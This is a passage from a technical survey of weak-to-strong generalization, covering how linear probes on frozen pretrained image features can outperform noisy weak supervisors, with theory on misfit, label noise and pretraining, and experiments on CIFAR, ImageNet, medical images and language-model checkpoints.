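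Better features have since made the effect clear even with a simple classifier. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, trained an ordinary logistic regression on frozen DINOv2 features with no correction for noise. They used CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, versions of the CIFAR datasets with real human labelling mistakes. On the worst set of CIFAR-10 labels, of which 40.2% are wrong, the classifier reached 95.7% accuracy. On CIFAR-100N it reached 83.2%, compared with 73.8% for the best specialised method on the public leaderboard. They chose the classifier's settings by cross-validation on the noisy labels, without using the true labels. As they randomly flipped more labels, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained end to end fell steadily, while classifiers on three kinds of pretrained features stayed almost level, at accuracies that depended on the features.

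This result strongly supports the averaging account, though the labels came from people instead of a weaker classifier. Human labeling errors on CIFAR-10 may be nearly random with respect to DINOv2's features. Zhu and colleagues estimated this by comparing a classifier trained on the true labels with one trained on the noisy labels, and conjectured that the two best predictions differ on at most 4% of images.

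### Confusions between similar classes

When classes form tight groups, a regularised probe acts roughly like a vote inside each group. The true class wins as long as no single wrong class has more votes. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the labels is wrong and the most common wrong class takes a share $c$ of those errors, the condition is $1 - \alpha > \alpha c$, or

$$\alpha < \frac{1}{1 + c}$$

Xue and colleagues prove a version of this for sub-classes of equal size. With ten classes and errors spread evenly over the other nine, $c = 1/9$, and the probe can tolerate up to 90% wrong labels. If every error goes to the same wrong class, the limit is 50%. For example, if a supervisor labels 45% of malamutes correctly and 50% as huskies, the student would learn to label nearly all malamutes as huskies and would do worse on that breed than its supervisor.

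Concentrated errors are also harder to correct in experiments. Ghosh and Lan's pretrained network lost 7.5 points on CIFAR-100 when they randomised half the labels, but 21.1 points when they moved 40% of the labels to a similar class.

A vote also fails when the errors depend on where in the group an image lies. Zhu and colleagues analyze this case using a measure they call relative signal strength. At each point of feature space, it divides the most likely class's lead over its rivals under the noisy labels by the same lead under the true labels. If the true class is certain, and the noisy labels at that point are 60% right with 30% going to the nearest rival, the strength is 0.3. If the most common noisy label is wrong, the strength is zero. For a classifier chosen by its fit to the noisy labels, the extra error is at most the share of images with a strength of $\kappa$ or less, plus a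 term that shrinks as $1/(\kappa\sqrt{n})$. More data reduces only the second term, and in the worst case no method that uses only the noisy labels can do much better.

AlexNet always gives the same photograph the same label, so its mistakes aren't random, but they can look random given only DINO's features. For example, two huskies with nearly identical DINO features might get different AlexNet labels because of a texture that AlexNet's features record and DINO's barely do. The probe can average over such differences. But mistakes that follow something DINO's features do capture, such as snow behind the dog, leave whole regions of feature space with zero signal. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), a survey, also treats weak teachers as a source of noise that a fixed flip rate need not describe.

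The worked model shows that a probe can correct wrong labels even with zero signal. With the supervisor that labels by $v$, about 30% of images lie where the weak label is always wrong, yet the averaging probe corrects most of them. The worst-case bound covers every possible arrangement of classes, while the probe benefits here from classes that form two compact clouds. Correcting the labels also means that the probe fits them less well. This remaining disagreement is the misfit, and later theory relates it to the size of the gain.

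Medical images are a harder test than CIFAR. In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) trained small classifiers on frozen DINOv2 features with 40% of the labels corrupted, either at random or by swapping similar diagnoses. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each class.

| Data and classifier | True labels | 40% random errors | 40% similar-class errors |
|---|---|---|---|
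| Blood cells, two-layer classifier | 98.5% | 89.4% | 82.3% |
| Skin lesions, two-layer classifier | 68.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
| Skin lesions, linear probe | 62.2% | 40.9% | 48.1% |

DINOv2's features separate the blood cells almost perfectly, and the classifier stays well above the 60% accuracy of its labels. Similar-class errors do more harm than random ones, as expected from the vote. On skin lesions, where the features separate the diagnoses poorly, random errors lower the linear probe's balanced accuracy by about 21 points. Balanced accuracy is not directly comparable with the 60% of labels that are correct, but the direction matches the two-cloud model at low $\mu$.

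On skin lesions, however, the order of the two error types is reversed, probably because the classes differ so much in size. The largest class has 54 times as many images as the smallest. Random flips move so many of its images into the smallest class that they outnumber the correctly labelled ones there by about five to one. Xue and colleagues' guarantee accounts for this imbalance. With eight classes of equal size it allows up to 87.5% random errors, but at a ratio of 54 to 1 it allows only about 11%. ImageNet's classes are nearly equal in size, so the AlexNet experiment avoids this problem.

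Li and Wang tried early-learning regularisation, which penalises a classifier for drifting from its own earlier predictions. On blood cells, it raised the score under similar-class errors from 82.3% to 96.3%. On skin lesions, it added about 10 points under random errors and nothing under similar-class errors, where the early predictions were presumably poor. Such a penalty can protect what the features make easy to learn, but it can't separate classes that the features don't distinguish.

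The backbone that performs best with true labels may not perform best when some labels are wrong. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) compared three pretrained backbones on chest X-rays by AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random image with a finding above one without it. With clean labels, DINOv3 scored 90.3, DINOv2 89.0 and ImageNet pretraining 86.4. With 40% synthetic label noise, DINOv3 fell to 77.9, below both DINOv2 and ImageNet pretraining, which scored 80.7. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, DINOv3 lost 33.9 points and ImageNet pretraining lost 1.2. If weak supervisors' errors have similar effects to this noise, choosing a student by its accuracy on true labels could pick the wrong backbone.

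## Formulas that tie the gain to the two models' features

The two-cloud model gives exact answers only because its features have a simple, known shape. Theorists have also derived formulas for features of nearly any shape. They have related the gain to the student's misfit, to the label patterns each model's features can express, and to the number of feature dimensions the two models share. These formulas treat the student as a simple function trained on frozen features, so they apply most directly to linear probes. They also describe loss instead of accuracy, and a student can lower its loss without changing any predicted class.

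### Misfit under squared loss

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that a student's gain is at least as large as its misfit. Their setting is regression, where the label is a number. Write $f^*$ for the true labelling, $f_w$ for the supervisor and $f_s$ for the student, and let $d(f,g)$ be the mean squared difference between two functions over all images. The theorem is

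$$d(f_s, f^*) \le d(f_w, f^*) - d(f_s, f_w)$$

The last term is the misfit. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18. Anyone can estimate the misfit on new images without true labels, because it only compares the student with the supervisor.

The theorem makes no assumptions about the supervisor but three about the student. First, some function of the student's features must reproduce the true labelling exactly, a condition called realizability. Second, the functions available to the student must form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two is also available. Linear functions of the features meet this condition. Third, the student must find the available function closest to the supervisor.

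The proof is geometric. Picture every function as a point and the student's available functions as a convex region. The true labelling lies inside the region, the supervisor usually lies outside, and the student is the point of the region nearest to the supervisor. Now move a fraction $t$ of the way from the student towards the true labelling. Convexity keeps this point inside the region, and its squared distance to the supervisor is

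$$d(f_s,f_w) - 2t\,\mathbb{E}[(f^*-f_s)(f_w-f_s)] + t^2 d(f_s,f^*)$$

If the expectation in the middle were positive, a small step would bring the point closer to the supervisor than the student is, which is impossible. The expectation is therefore zero or negative, so the angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. At $t=1$ the point is the true labelling and the expression equals $d(f_w,f^*)$, which is therefore at least $d(f_s,f_w) + d(f_s,f^*)$, as the theorem states.

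For unpenalised linear functions, the student could also step in the opposite direction, so the expectation is zero and the gain equals the misfit. The supervisor's error then splits into two perpendicular parts. The student copies the part its features can express and drops the rest. The misfit is the size of the dropped part.

The same argument applies to penalties on the weights, because all probes with weights below a given length also form a convex set. If short weights are enough to fit the true labels but reproducing the supervisor's mistakes takes long ones, a probe within the limit can fit the true labels but cannot copy the supervisor exactly. The ridge regression in the two-cloud model gains for much the same reason.

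Realizability rarely holds exactly, so Charikar and colleagues also prove a version in which even the best function of the student's features has an error of $\varepsilon$, and the student trains on only $n$ images. The guarantee weakens by a term of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and by terms that shrink like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving those last terms takes 16 times as many images.

For an unpenalised linear student with unlimited images, the cost of imperfect features has a simple form. Let $r_w$ be the part of the supervisor's function that the student's features cannot express, and $r_*$ the corresponding part of the true labelling. Then

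$$\text{gain} = \text{misfit} - 2\,\mathbb{E}[r_w r_*]$$

The correction is positive when the supervisor has correct information that the student's features lack. The student drops that information, and the omission is counted in the misfit as if it were a corrected mistake. The correction can be as large as $2\sqrt{\text{misfit}\cdot\varepsilon}$. With a misfit of 0.12 and $\varepsilon = 0.04$, that is 0.139, enough to make the gain negative. In the two-cloud model, the gain was negative for the student whose features separated the classes poorly, and that student ended up less accurate than its labels.

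In experiments on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain roughly equalled the misfit. They also found that with few training samples, a less expressive model could learn better features than a more expressive one, and should then count as the strong model. To choose among several supervisors, they suggest keeping the student with the smallest value of its supervisor's error minus the misfit.

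### Misfit under cross-entropy

Image classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, for which the argument above does not directly work. Mulgund and Pabbaraju adapt it in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* by using Bregman divergences, a family of measures that behave partly like squared distance. Each one starts from a convex function $\psi$ and measures how far $\psi$ at one point lies above the tangent drawn at another:

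$$D_\psi(p,q) = \psi(p) - \psi(q) - \langle \nabla\psi(q),\, p-q\rangle$$

Choosing $\psi(p)=p^2$ gives squared distance. Choosing negative entropy gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\text{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_k p_k\log(p_k/q_k)$. The cross-entropy (XE) between the true class probabilities and a model's differs from their KL divergence only by a constant that doesn't depend on the model, so lowering one lowers the other by the same amount. Bregman divergences obey the same inequality for the nearest point of a convex set, and the result, averaged over images, is

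$$\text{XE}(f^*\|f_s) \le \text{XE}(f^*\|f_w) - \text{KL}(f_s\|f_w)$$

The misfit term puts the student's output first, while ordinary training on weak labels minimises $\text{KL}(f_w\|f_s)$, which puts the supervisor's output first. Suppose AlexNet gives a photograph 60% husky and 40% malamute. A student that copies these numbers has a loss of zero in either order. A student that answers 99% husky has a loss of 1.18 in the ordinary order but only 0.46 in the reversed one. The reversed loss penalises a student less for settling on one of the classes to which its supervisor gives substantial probability.

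The convexity requirement causes another difficulty, because the average of two softmax probes is generally not a softmax probe. Mulgund and Pabbaraju address this by training a weighted average of $k$ probes, which they call heads, on the same features. With $c$ classes, the inequality then holds up to an error of order $\sqrt{c/k}$, provided that the heads do not assign probabilities too close to zero. But training becomes harder, because the objective is no longer convex in the weights and the optimiser may miss its minimum.

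The constant in that error term is large, and it grows as the heads assign smaller probabilities to some classes. Even when the heads spread probability evenly, which makes the constant smallest, the error term in the proof with 100 heads is at least 5 for 10 classes and at least 50,000 for ImageNet's 1,000. Uniform guessing has a cross-entropy of 2.3 for 10 classes and 6.9 for 1,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful at these settings. The experiments are better read as a check on whether gain follows misfit in practice, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju note that their results look much tighter than their bound.

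Their synthetic test used a two-layer network to supervise an eight-layer one on 100 tasks, repeated for 2, 10, 50 and 100 classes. Gain and misfit were nearly equal, with more scatter at 100 classes. When GPT-2 supervised three larger models of the same family on four text datasets, larger students had higher misfit and lower test loss.

### Misfit with AlexNet and DINO

For images, Mulgund and Pabbaraju followed Burns and colleagues in using AlexNet as the supervisor and linear heads on frozen DINO ResNet-50 and ViT-B/8 models as the students. They ran the experiment on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Each student combined 100 heads trained with the reversed KL loss, and the results are averages over 10 training runs with the same AlexNet.

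On both datasets, the backbone with the larger misfit had the lower test loss and the higher accuracy. This agrees with the theory, but both comparisons use the same pair of backbones.

On ImageNet, the ViT-B/8 student exceeded the 64.2% accuracy that Burns and colleagues reported. This is weak evidence for the new training method, because the released code and the later tuned rerun also exceeded that figure with ordinary training. Mulgund and Pabbaraju also changed the direction of the loss and the number of heads at the same time, and left a direct comparison with the standard method to future work.

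They then tried 1, 10, 50 and 100 heads on the largest student for each dataset. On CIFAR-10 and the text datasets, the difference between misfit and gain shrank as they added heads and then levelled off. On ImageNet it showed no such trend. They suspect that even 100 heads are too few for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which would fit the $\sqrt{c/k}$ term.

Under the inequality, the gain should be at least as large as the misfit, but on the real datasets the misfit was consistently larger. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of this to a failure of realizability, since the students had a substantial test loss even when trained on true labels. With squared loss, the misfit could exceed the gain because some of the student's disagreement with AlexNet corrects AlexNet's mistakes, while some comes from distinctions that AlexNet makes correctly and the DINO features do not support. Both kinds add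 to the misfit, but only the first adds to the gain.

To check this explanation, they replaced the true test labels with the predictions of the best student trained on true labels, which the features can express by construction. Gain and misfit then agreed much better. This supports the geometry of the theorem, but it changes what the gain means, because an image that the student trained on true labels misclassifies now counts as correct when the weakly trained student makes the same mistake. The replacement also removes the distance between the features and the true classes, which is what distinguishes one backbone from another.

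Without realizability, a large misfit does not indicate a good backbone. A ViT-B/8 with untrained weights would disagree with AlexNet on most images and would almost certainly be less accurate. Misfit can rank students only when every student's features come close to determining the classes.

### What each model's features can express

The misfit is known only after the student has trained. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) derive a formula that depends on the two models' features before training on the task. Like the 2022 paper on contrastive features and label noise that Xue and Mirzasoleiman co-wrote, the theory separates the large directions of the features from the small ones.

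Both models train by ridge regression on fixed features. The theory splits each model's features into a principal part, whose pattern of variation a sample of images reproduces accurately, and a remainder that behaves like small noise spread evenly over many directions. Only the principal part affects predictions on new images. For $n$ images, let $K$ be the $n \times n$ table of inner products between the images' principal features, and define

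$$P = \tfrac{1}{n}K\left(\tfrac{1}{n}K + (\beta+\gamma) I\right)^{-1}$$

Here $\beta$ is the ridge penalty and $\gamma$ is an extra penalty that the noisy remainder supplies. The matrix $P$ takes a list of labels for the $n$ images and returns the part that the model can express. It keeps almost all of a label pattern that follows a direction of large variation in the features and almost none of one that follows a direction of small variation. With $P_w$ for the supervisor, $P_s$ for the student and $y$ for the true labels, the main result is

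$$\text{prediction gap} \approx \tfrac{1}{n}\left\|P_s (I-P_w)\, y\right\|^2$$

The prediction gap is the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and those of the same model trained on true labels. In the formula, $I-P_w$ is applied to the true labels first, which leaves the part that the supervisor can't express. $P_s$ then keeps the part of that remainder that the student can express.

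A distinction that the student can learn and the supervisor cannot widens the gap between the student and its ceiling, which is the same model trained on true labels. Suppose DINO's features separate huskies from malamutes and AlexNet's do not. AlexNet's weak labels then contain no information about the difference, so a DINO student that fits them also confuses the breeds, while one trained on true labels would have learned to tell them apart. If neither model's features separated the breeds, the student and its ceiling would make the same mistakes, and the distinction would add nothing to the gap.

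This is one possible explanation for why the ViT-B/8 student in Burns and colleagues' experiment ended much further below its ceiling than the ResNet-50 student did. Richer features raise the student's ceiling, but they also increase the amount that the student fails to learn from AlexNet.

With a light penalty and well-behaved features, the student's error is approximately the prediction gap plus the ceiling's error. If the ceiling has no error, the gain is the part of the supervisor's error that the student's features cannot express. This equals the misfit, so the two accounts give the same gain when the assumptions of both hold.

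Xue and colleagues work through a small example. The label $y$ is a standard Gaussian number. The student's first feature is exactly $y$, while the supervisor's is $\sqrt{\eta}\,y + \sqrt{1-\eta}\,\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is independent noise and $\eta$ sets the strength of the signal. All other features are noise. After training, the supervisor predicts

$$\eta y + \sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\,\zeta$$

The student's useful feature cannot express $\zeta$, so the student drops that term and predicts about $\eta y$. At $\eta=0.6$, the supervisor's error is 0.40, of which 0.24 comes from $\zeta$ and 0.16 from predicting only 60% of $y$. The student removes the error from $\zeta$ but copies the rest, so its error is 0.16. Measured by error, the PGR is 60%, and in general it equals $\eta$.

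The copied part does less harm in classification than under squared error. If the task were only to predict whether $y$ is positive, the supervisor would be right about 78% of the time and the student would nearly always be right, since multiplying $y$ by 0.6 does not change its sign. In the two-cloud model, random label errors likewise shrank the probe's weights without turning them in the wrong direction.

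The student in this example also fits the weak labels almost perfectly on its training images, including the supervisor's errors. It stores the $\zeta$ terms in its many noise features, which have no effect on new images. This harmless memorising needs far more features than images, and the example requires the number of features to grow faster than the square of the number of images. In the ImageNet experiment, a probe on ViT-B/8 has 768 features for 40,000 images, so this mechanism can't explain its gain.

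### A prediction without labels

Xue and colleagues remove the true labels from the formula by taking the worst case over all labellings. This leaves the operator norm of $P_s(I-P_w)$, the largest factor by which the matrix can multiply the length of any vector of labels. The smaller this norm, the closer the student should come to its ceiling.

To compute the norm, Xue and colleagues keep only the feature directions whose variance exceeds a chosen fraction of the largest variance, and they replace $\beta+\gamma$ with a single penalty, which they also choose. These choices matter because, if each $P$ simply kept or removed whole directions, the norm would equal 1 whenever the student had more directions than the supervisor, and so could not be used for ranking.

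They tested the norm by holding the student fixed and varying the supervisor:

| Task | Student | Supervisors | Student training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three molecular properties | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Linear regression on frozen features |
| Two datasets of moral judgements | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 text-embedding models | Linear classifier on frozen features |
| Three text-classification datasets | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Full fine-tuning |

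In all three groups, the norm correlated strongly with the student's error, even under full fine-tuning, which the theory does not cover directly. The norm was also more informative than the supervisor's size. Among the smaller supervisors in the last group, whose activation vectors had at most 8,000 numbers, size predicted the student's error poorly while the norm still tracked it. One reason may be that the supervisors differed in pretraining as well as size. Among the small transformers, some models of width 64 were better supervisors than some of width 128, probably because they had pretrained for longer.

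None of these experiments uses images, and they compare supervisors for a fixed student, not student backbones. With the student fixed, the ceiling stays the same, so the norm needs to predict only how far each supervisor holds the student back. Comparing DINO ResNet-50 with ViT-B/8 under one AlexNet supervisor also changes the ceiling, and the norm contains no information about the ceiling. Ranking backbones would require at least both the norm and the probe accuracy on true labels.

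### Variance and shared dimensions

The earlier accounts mostly concern supervisors that cannot represent the true labelling. *Discrepancies are Virtue*, by Dong, Li and colleagues, explains why students also gain on easy tasks, where both models have good enough features. In their account, the supervisor learned from a limited number of noisy labels, and the student can average out some of the resulting error. The paper's slides describe the student as having no new knowledge but being "more efficient in utilizing existing knowledge".

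The supervisor trains on $n$ labeled images, where each label is the true value plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. It then labels $N$ more images for the student. Both are linear models on frozen features. Although a feature vector may have thousands of entries, the theory assumes that the supervisor's features vary only within a subspace $V_w$ of intrinsic dimension $d_w$, and the student's within a subspace $V_s$ of intrinsic dimension $d_s$. The overlap $d_{s\wedge w}$ is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. It is 0 when they are perpendicular and equals the smaller of the two dimensions when one subspace contains the other.

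The random part of a model's error is its variance. Let $v = \sigma^2/(n-d_w-1)$ be the supervisor's variance per feature dimension. For Gaussian supervisor features, Dong and colleagues find that the student's variance is

$$v\,d_{s\wedge w} + v\,(d_w-d_{s\wedge w})\,\frac{d_s}{N}$$

The supervisor's variance is $v\,d_w$ in the slides and $\sigma^2 d_w/n$ in the paper. The two are close when $n$ is much larger than $d_w$.

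Noise in the supervisor's training labels shifts its weights in random directions within $V_w$. Where $V_w$ overlaps with $V_s$, the student can express the resulting mistakes, so it copies them no matter how many images the supervisor labels. Outside the overlap, the mistakes act like random label noise for the student, and fitting $d_s$ dimensions to $N$ images averages this noise down to a fraction $d_s/N$ of its size. This fraction plays the same role as $d/n$ in the two-cloud model. Dong and colleagues give the example of identifying a car's make when the supervisor uses the body design and the student uses the logo. Mistakes about body design have little to do with logos, so they tend to cancel when the student learns from many cars.

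Their synthetic experiment used $d_w=200$ and $d_s=100$, with overlaps of 10, 50 and 90. For these dimensions, the formula gives the student's variance as a share of its supervisor's:

| Overlap | $N = 1{,}000$ | $N = 10{,}000$ | Unlimited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5% | 6.0% | 5% |
| 50 | 32.5% | 25.8% | 25% |
| 90 | 50.5% | 45.6% | 45% |

More images help only until the inherited part of the error dominates. The experiment was repeated 40 times, and the measured errors matched the theory. With an overlap of 10, a moderate number of true labels and many weak ones, the student beat both its supervisor and a strong model trained directly on the supervisor's true labels. With an overlap of 90, it still beat the supervisor but not the directly trained model. Even at the lower overlap, direct training did better once there were enough true labels, so the PGR could fall while every model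 improved.

The theory requires the errors from imperfect features to be small compared with the label noise. When Dong and colleagues lowered the noise until the two were about equal, the student could fail to beat its supervisor. AlexNet on ImageNet probably doesn't meet this requirement. A probe on ViT-B/8 is far more accurate with the same training labels, so most of AlexNet's errors probably come from its features rather than from noisy or scarce labels.

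### CLIP and ResNets on face photographs

The main image experiment in *Discrepancies are Virtue* estimates people's ages on UTKFace, a set of 23,708 face photographs with ages from 0 to 116. Dong and colleagues used 20,000 for training and 3,708 for testing. The student was always a frozen CLIP ViT-B/32, and the supervisors were ResNets with 18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers. The student and supervisors all used ridge regression with a near-zero penalty of $10^{-6}$. Dong and colleagues defined a network's intrinsic dimension as the number of directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in its features.

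PGR tended to be higher when the student's intrinsic dimension was below the supervisor's and when the measured overlap was a smaller share of $d_w$. It fell as the supervisor received more true labels, and it rose with more weakly labelled images, though by less and less. PGR also rose as Dong and colleagues added more random noise to the training ages. This is the best evidence in the experiment for their mechanism, because label noise adds to the part of the supervisor's error that the student can average out. But PGR is relative, so a rise does not mean that the student became more accurate.

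The evidence about overlap is much weaker because of how Dong and colleagues measured it. ResNet and CLIP features have different lengths and no common axes, so the angles between their subspaces have no direct meaning. Dong and colleagues connected the two spaces with a random orthogonal matrix before computing the overlap. If that matrix is uniformly random, the expected overlap is $d_s d_w/D$ regardless of what either network learned, where $D$ is the longer of the two feature lengths.

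As a share of $d_w$, this overlap is $d_s/D$. With the student fixed, this share changes only with the length of the supervisor's features, which is 512 for the two smaller ResNets and 2,048 for the three larger ones. The reported link between low overlap and high PGR may therefore reflect a difference between small and large ResNets. Xue and colleagues avoid this problem by using matrices that compare the models through a shared set of images, and the same method would work for CLIP and the ResNets.

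### Better features or different features

In none of these accounts are better student features enough for a gain.

| Account | Better student features | Difference from the supervisor | Test on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfit | Needed, so that the features determine the true labels | Needed, because a student that can copy the supervisor exactly gains nothing | AlexNet with two DINO backbones |
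| Principal features | Raise the ceiling, but can widen the gap to it | Needed, because the student repeats every error it can express | None |
| Intrinsic dimension | Not needed if both models' features are already good | Needed, because only errors outside the overlap average out | CLIP with five ResNets, on ages |

Features can separate the classes well and still produce no gain. If the activations of AlexNet's last hidden layer were appended to the ViT-B/8 features, a probe trained on enough true labels would do at least as well as one on the original features, so the classes would be no less separable. But the student could reproduce AlexNet exactly. If it trained to convergence on unlimited weak labels without a penalty, its misfit would be zero and all three accounts would predict no gain. Early stopping or a penalty might still preserve some gain, as in the two-cloud model. Burns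 and colleagues' test on science questions had the same structure, and the students barely improved.

Conversely, the intrinsic-dimension account allows a student to gain even when its features are no better than its supervisor's. Two networks that are equally good on true labels but rely on different evidence should be able to teach each other, as long as label noise causes most of their errors. The test proposed earlier for AlexNet, with a student whose probe reaches only 56.6% on true labels, would show whether this happens on ImageNet. Dong and colleagues also cite concurrent experiments by Goel and colleagues, in which the student's performance had a strong negative correlation with its similarity to the supervisor.

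A backbone that separates ImageNet's classes much better than AlexNet probably also represents images differently, so its student could gain more for either reason. Mulgund and Pabbaraju compared students built on two backbones that differ in both respects, and Dong and colleagues varied the supervisor. Separating the explanations would require backbones with similar probe accuracy but different similarity to AlexNet, measured with the kernel matrices of Xue and colleagues. If separability alone mattered, students built on these backbones would gain about the same amount. All three accounts instead predict a larger gain for the backbone whose features are worse at reproducing AlexNet's mistakes.

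## Whether the gain needs pretraining

The formulas based on misfit, principal features and intrinsic dimension take the student's features as given, whether or not pretraining produced them. Theorists disagree about whether untrained features are enough. Yao and colleagues call pretraining an essential prerequisite for weak-to-strong generalization. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a student can far outperform its supervisor even when its features come from random weights. Both results can hold because the two models differ in what the student has to learn and in how many weak labels it gets.

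### Pretraining as a starting direction

In Yao and colleagues' model, an input is a vector of $d$ random numbers that vary more along one direction than along the others:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; I + \lambda v v^\top)$$

The unit vector $v$ stands for the strongest pattern in the pretraining data, and $\lambda$ is the extra variance along it. The true label is $f(v_* \cdot x)$, a nonlinear function of the input's position along the direction $v_*$. The alignment coefficient $\rho = |v \cdot v_*|$ is 1 if the strongest pattern in the data also determines the label and 0 if the two directions are perpendicular. The student predicts $f(w \cdot x)$, where $w$ is a unit vector that training has to turn towards $v_*$. The weak supervisor has the same form, and its direction has a fixed positive overlap with $v_*$.

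Yao and colleagues choose an $f$ with no linear or quadratic trend, which makes $v_*$ hard to find from a random start. A student whose overlap with $v_*$ is a small number $m$ is then pulled towards $v_*$ with a strength of only about $m^2$. A random direction in 200 dimensions has an overlap of about 0.07, so the pull is around 0.005. If the number of training examples is proportional to $d$, noise in the training steps overwhelms this pull, and the student stays almost perpendicular to $v_*$ even when it trains on true labels. The ceiling is then no better than an uninformed guess and worse than the supervisor.

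Yao and colleagues represent pretraining by principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variance in unlabelled data. The student starts from that direction, and the weak labels determine which way along it to point. If $\lambda$ and $\rho$ are large enough, the student starts inside a region around $v_*$ where

$$\langle \nabla L(w),\, w - v_* \rangle \ge \mu r^2 - \phi r$$

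Here $L$ is the loss on the weak labels, $r$ is the distance from $w$ to $v_*$, $\mu$ measures the curvature of the true loss, and $\phi$ bounds how far the supervisor's mistakes distort the gradient. The right-hand side is positive whenever $r$ exceeds $\phi/\mu$, and a small training step then brings the student closer to $v_*$. The student improves at first, then stalls at a distance from $v_*$ that depends on the supervisor's mistakes. For three example functions, the proof covers a region of only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees around $v_*$, but in simulations the useful region extended to about 50 degrees.

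In one set of simulations, the supervisor had an overlap of 0.5 with $v_*$. A student that started at 0.1 never beat it, while students that started at 0.7 or 0.9 did. This comparison shows little, because the students that won were closer to the truth than their supervisor before they saw any weak label. In a more informative simulation, a student that started from an alignment of 0.4, with a larger error than its supervisor, still ended up ahead for learning rates between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$. Pretraining can therefore help even when the student doesn't start out better than the supervisor.

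The model also assumes that the supervisor overlaps with $v_*$. A supervisor that had to find $v_*$ from a random start with equally few labels would fail too, so it needs either pretraining or many more labels. AlexNet had many more labels than its DINO students did.

### Checkpoints of two language models

Yao and colleagues tested their account on language models, so the results apply to images only by analogy. They used 154 public checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from that of OLMo-7B. The task was to pick the more helpful, or the more harmless, of two replies. At each checkpoint they froze the model, added a linear classifier, and trained it for one epoch on 4,000 examples labelled by a smaller model, such as Pythia-1B.

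For roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, the student did not beat its supervisor. Its accuracy then rose and eventually levelled off, with fluctuations. Yao and colleagues compared student accuracy with the accuracy of a linear probe on true labels, using the first 50 checkpoints, and also with the model's ordinary evaluation loss. The table gives $R^2$, the share of variation in student accuracy that each measure explains.

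| Model and task | Linear-probe accuracy | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |

Probe accuracy was the better predictor in three of the four cases. Part of this advantage comes from the student itself being a linear probe. Student and probe accuracy also both rise steeply early in pretraining, so a high correlation over those checkpoints is easy to obtain.

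### Gains from untrained features

Medvedev and colleagues study two-layer networks. The hidden layer has fixed random weights and training adjusts only the output layer, so the student is a linear probe on unlearned features. The student has far more hidden units than the supervisor, which fits the true labels as well as its features allow. The student starts with all its output weights at zero and trains on unlimited examples labelled by the supervisor.

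Error here means squared error, scaled so that always predicting zero scores 1. If the hidden units are linear, the student's error can be as small as roughly the square of the supervisor's. For ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, the student's error is at most about the supervisor's error to the power 1.49. The ReLU rate depends on a widely tested but unproven assumption that random features behave like Gaussian ones, and both rates omit constants and logarithmic factors. In simulations with linear units, the student's error closely followed $1.12\,L^{2.03}$, where $L$ is the supervisor's error. By that formula, a supervisor error of 0.05 gives a student error of about 0.0026.

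As in the two-cloud model, the student gains because it learns the high-variance directions of its features first. After training for time $t$, it has copied a fraction $1 - e^{-s_k t}$ of the supervisor's output along direction $k$, where $s_k$ is larger for directions with more variance. At $t = 5$, it has copied 99.3% of the output along a direction with $s_k = 1$ and 4.9% along one with $s_k = 0.01$. Suppose the true labels depend only on the first direction. The supervisor still has some output along the second, because each of its few random units mixes all directions, and all of that output is error. The student keeps only 0.24% of this squared error. If training continues, the student copies everything and the gain disappears, so the gain requires early stopping.

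Medvedev and colleagues assume that the true labels follow the high-variance directions of the student's features, and the argument depends on this. Photographs probably don't satisfy the assumption, because random features of pixels vary mostly with things like brightness, which help little in telling a husky from a malamute. Pretraining may matter for images because it makes the high-variance directions separate the classes.

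Medvedev and colleagues also prove a limit on the gain. Training from zero output weights, with or without early stopping, produces a student whose training loss would not fall if all its predictions were scaled down. Geometrically, this puts the student inside a sphere whose diameter runs from the zero function to the supervisor. For a supervisor with error $L$, the centre of the sphere lies at a distance of $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1+3L}$ from the true labelling, and the radius is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1-L}$. The student can be no closer to the truth than the difference between the two, so

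$$\text{student error} \ge \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\sqrt{1+3L} - \sqrt{1-L}\right)^2 \ge \tfrac{3}{4}L^2$$

A student trained by a supervisor with an error of 0.9 has an error of at least 0.65, however good the student's features are. This limit also applies to pretrained backbones, as long as the new output layer starts from zero. It does not apply to a student that starts with a pretrained output layer, which might already be better at the task than its supervisor. It also doesn't limit accuracy in the same way, because scaling down the predictions doesn't change the predicted classes.

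### Learning new features from weak labels

Medvedev and colleagues' student avoids the trap in Yao and colleagues' model because it doesn't have to search for a direction. It has unlimited labels and an enormous number of random units, and its output layer only needs to combine those units. But for a polynomial target of degree $k$, the ReLU theorem requires a supervisor with on the order of $d^{2k}$ units, or about a million for a quadratic target in 32 dimensions.

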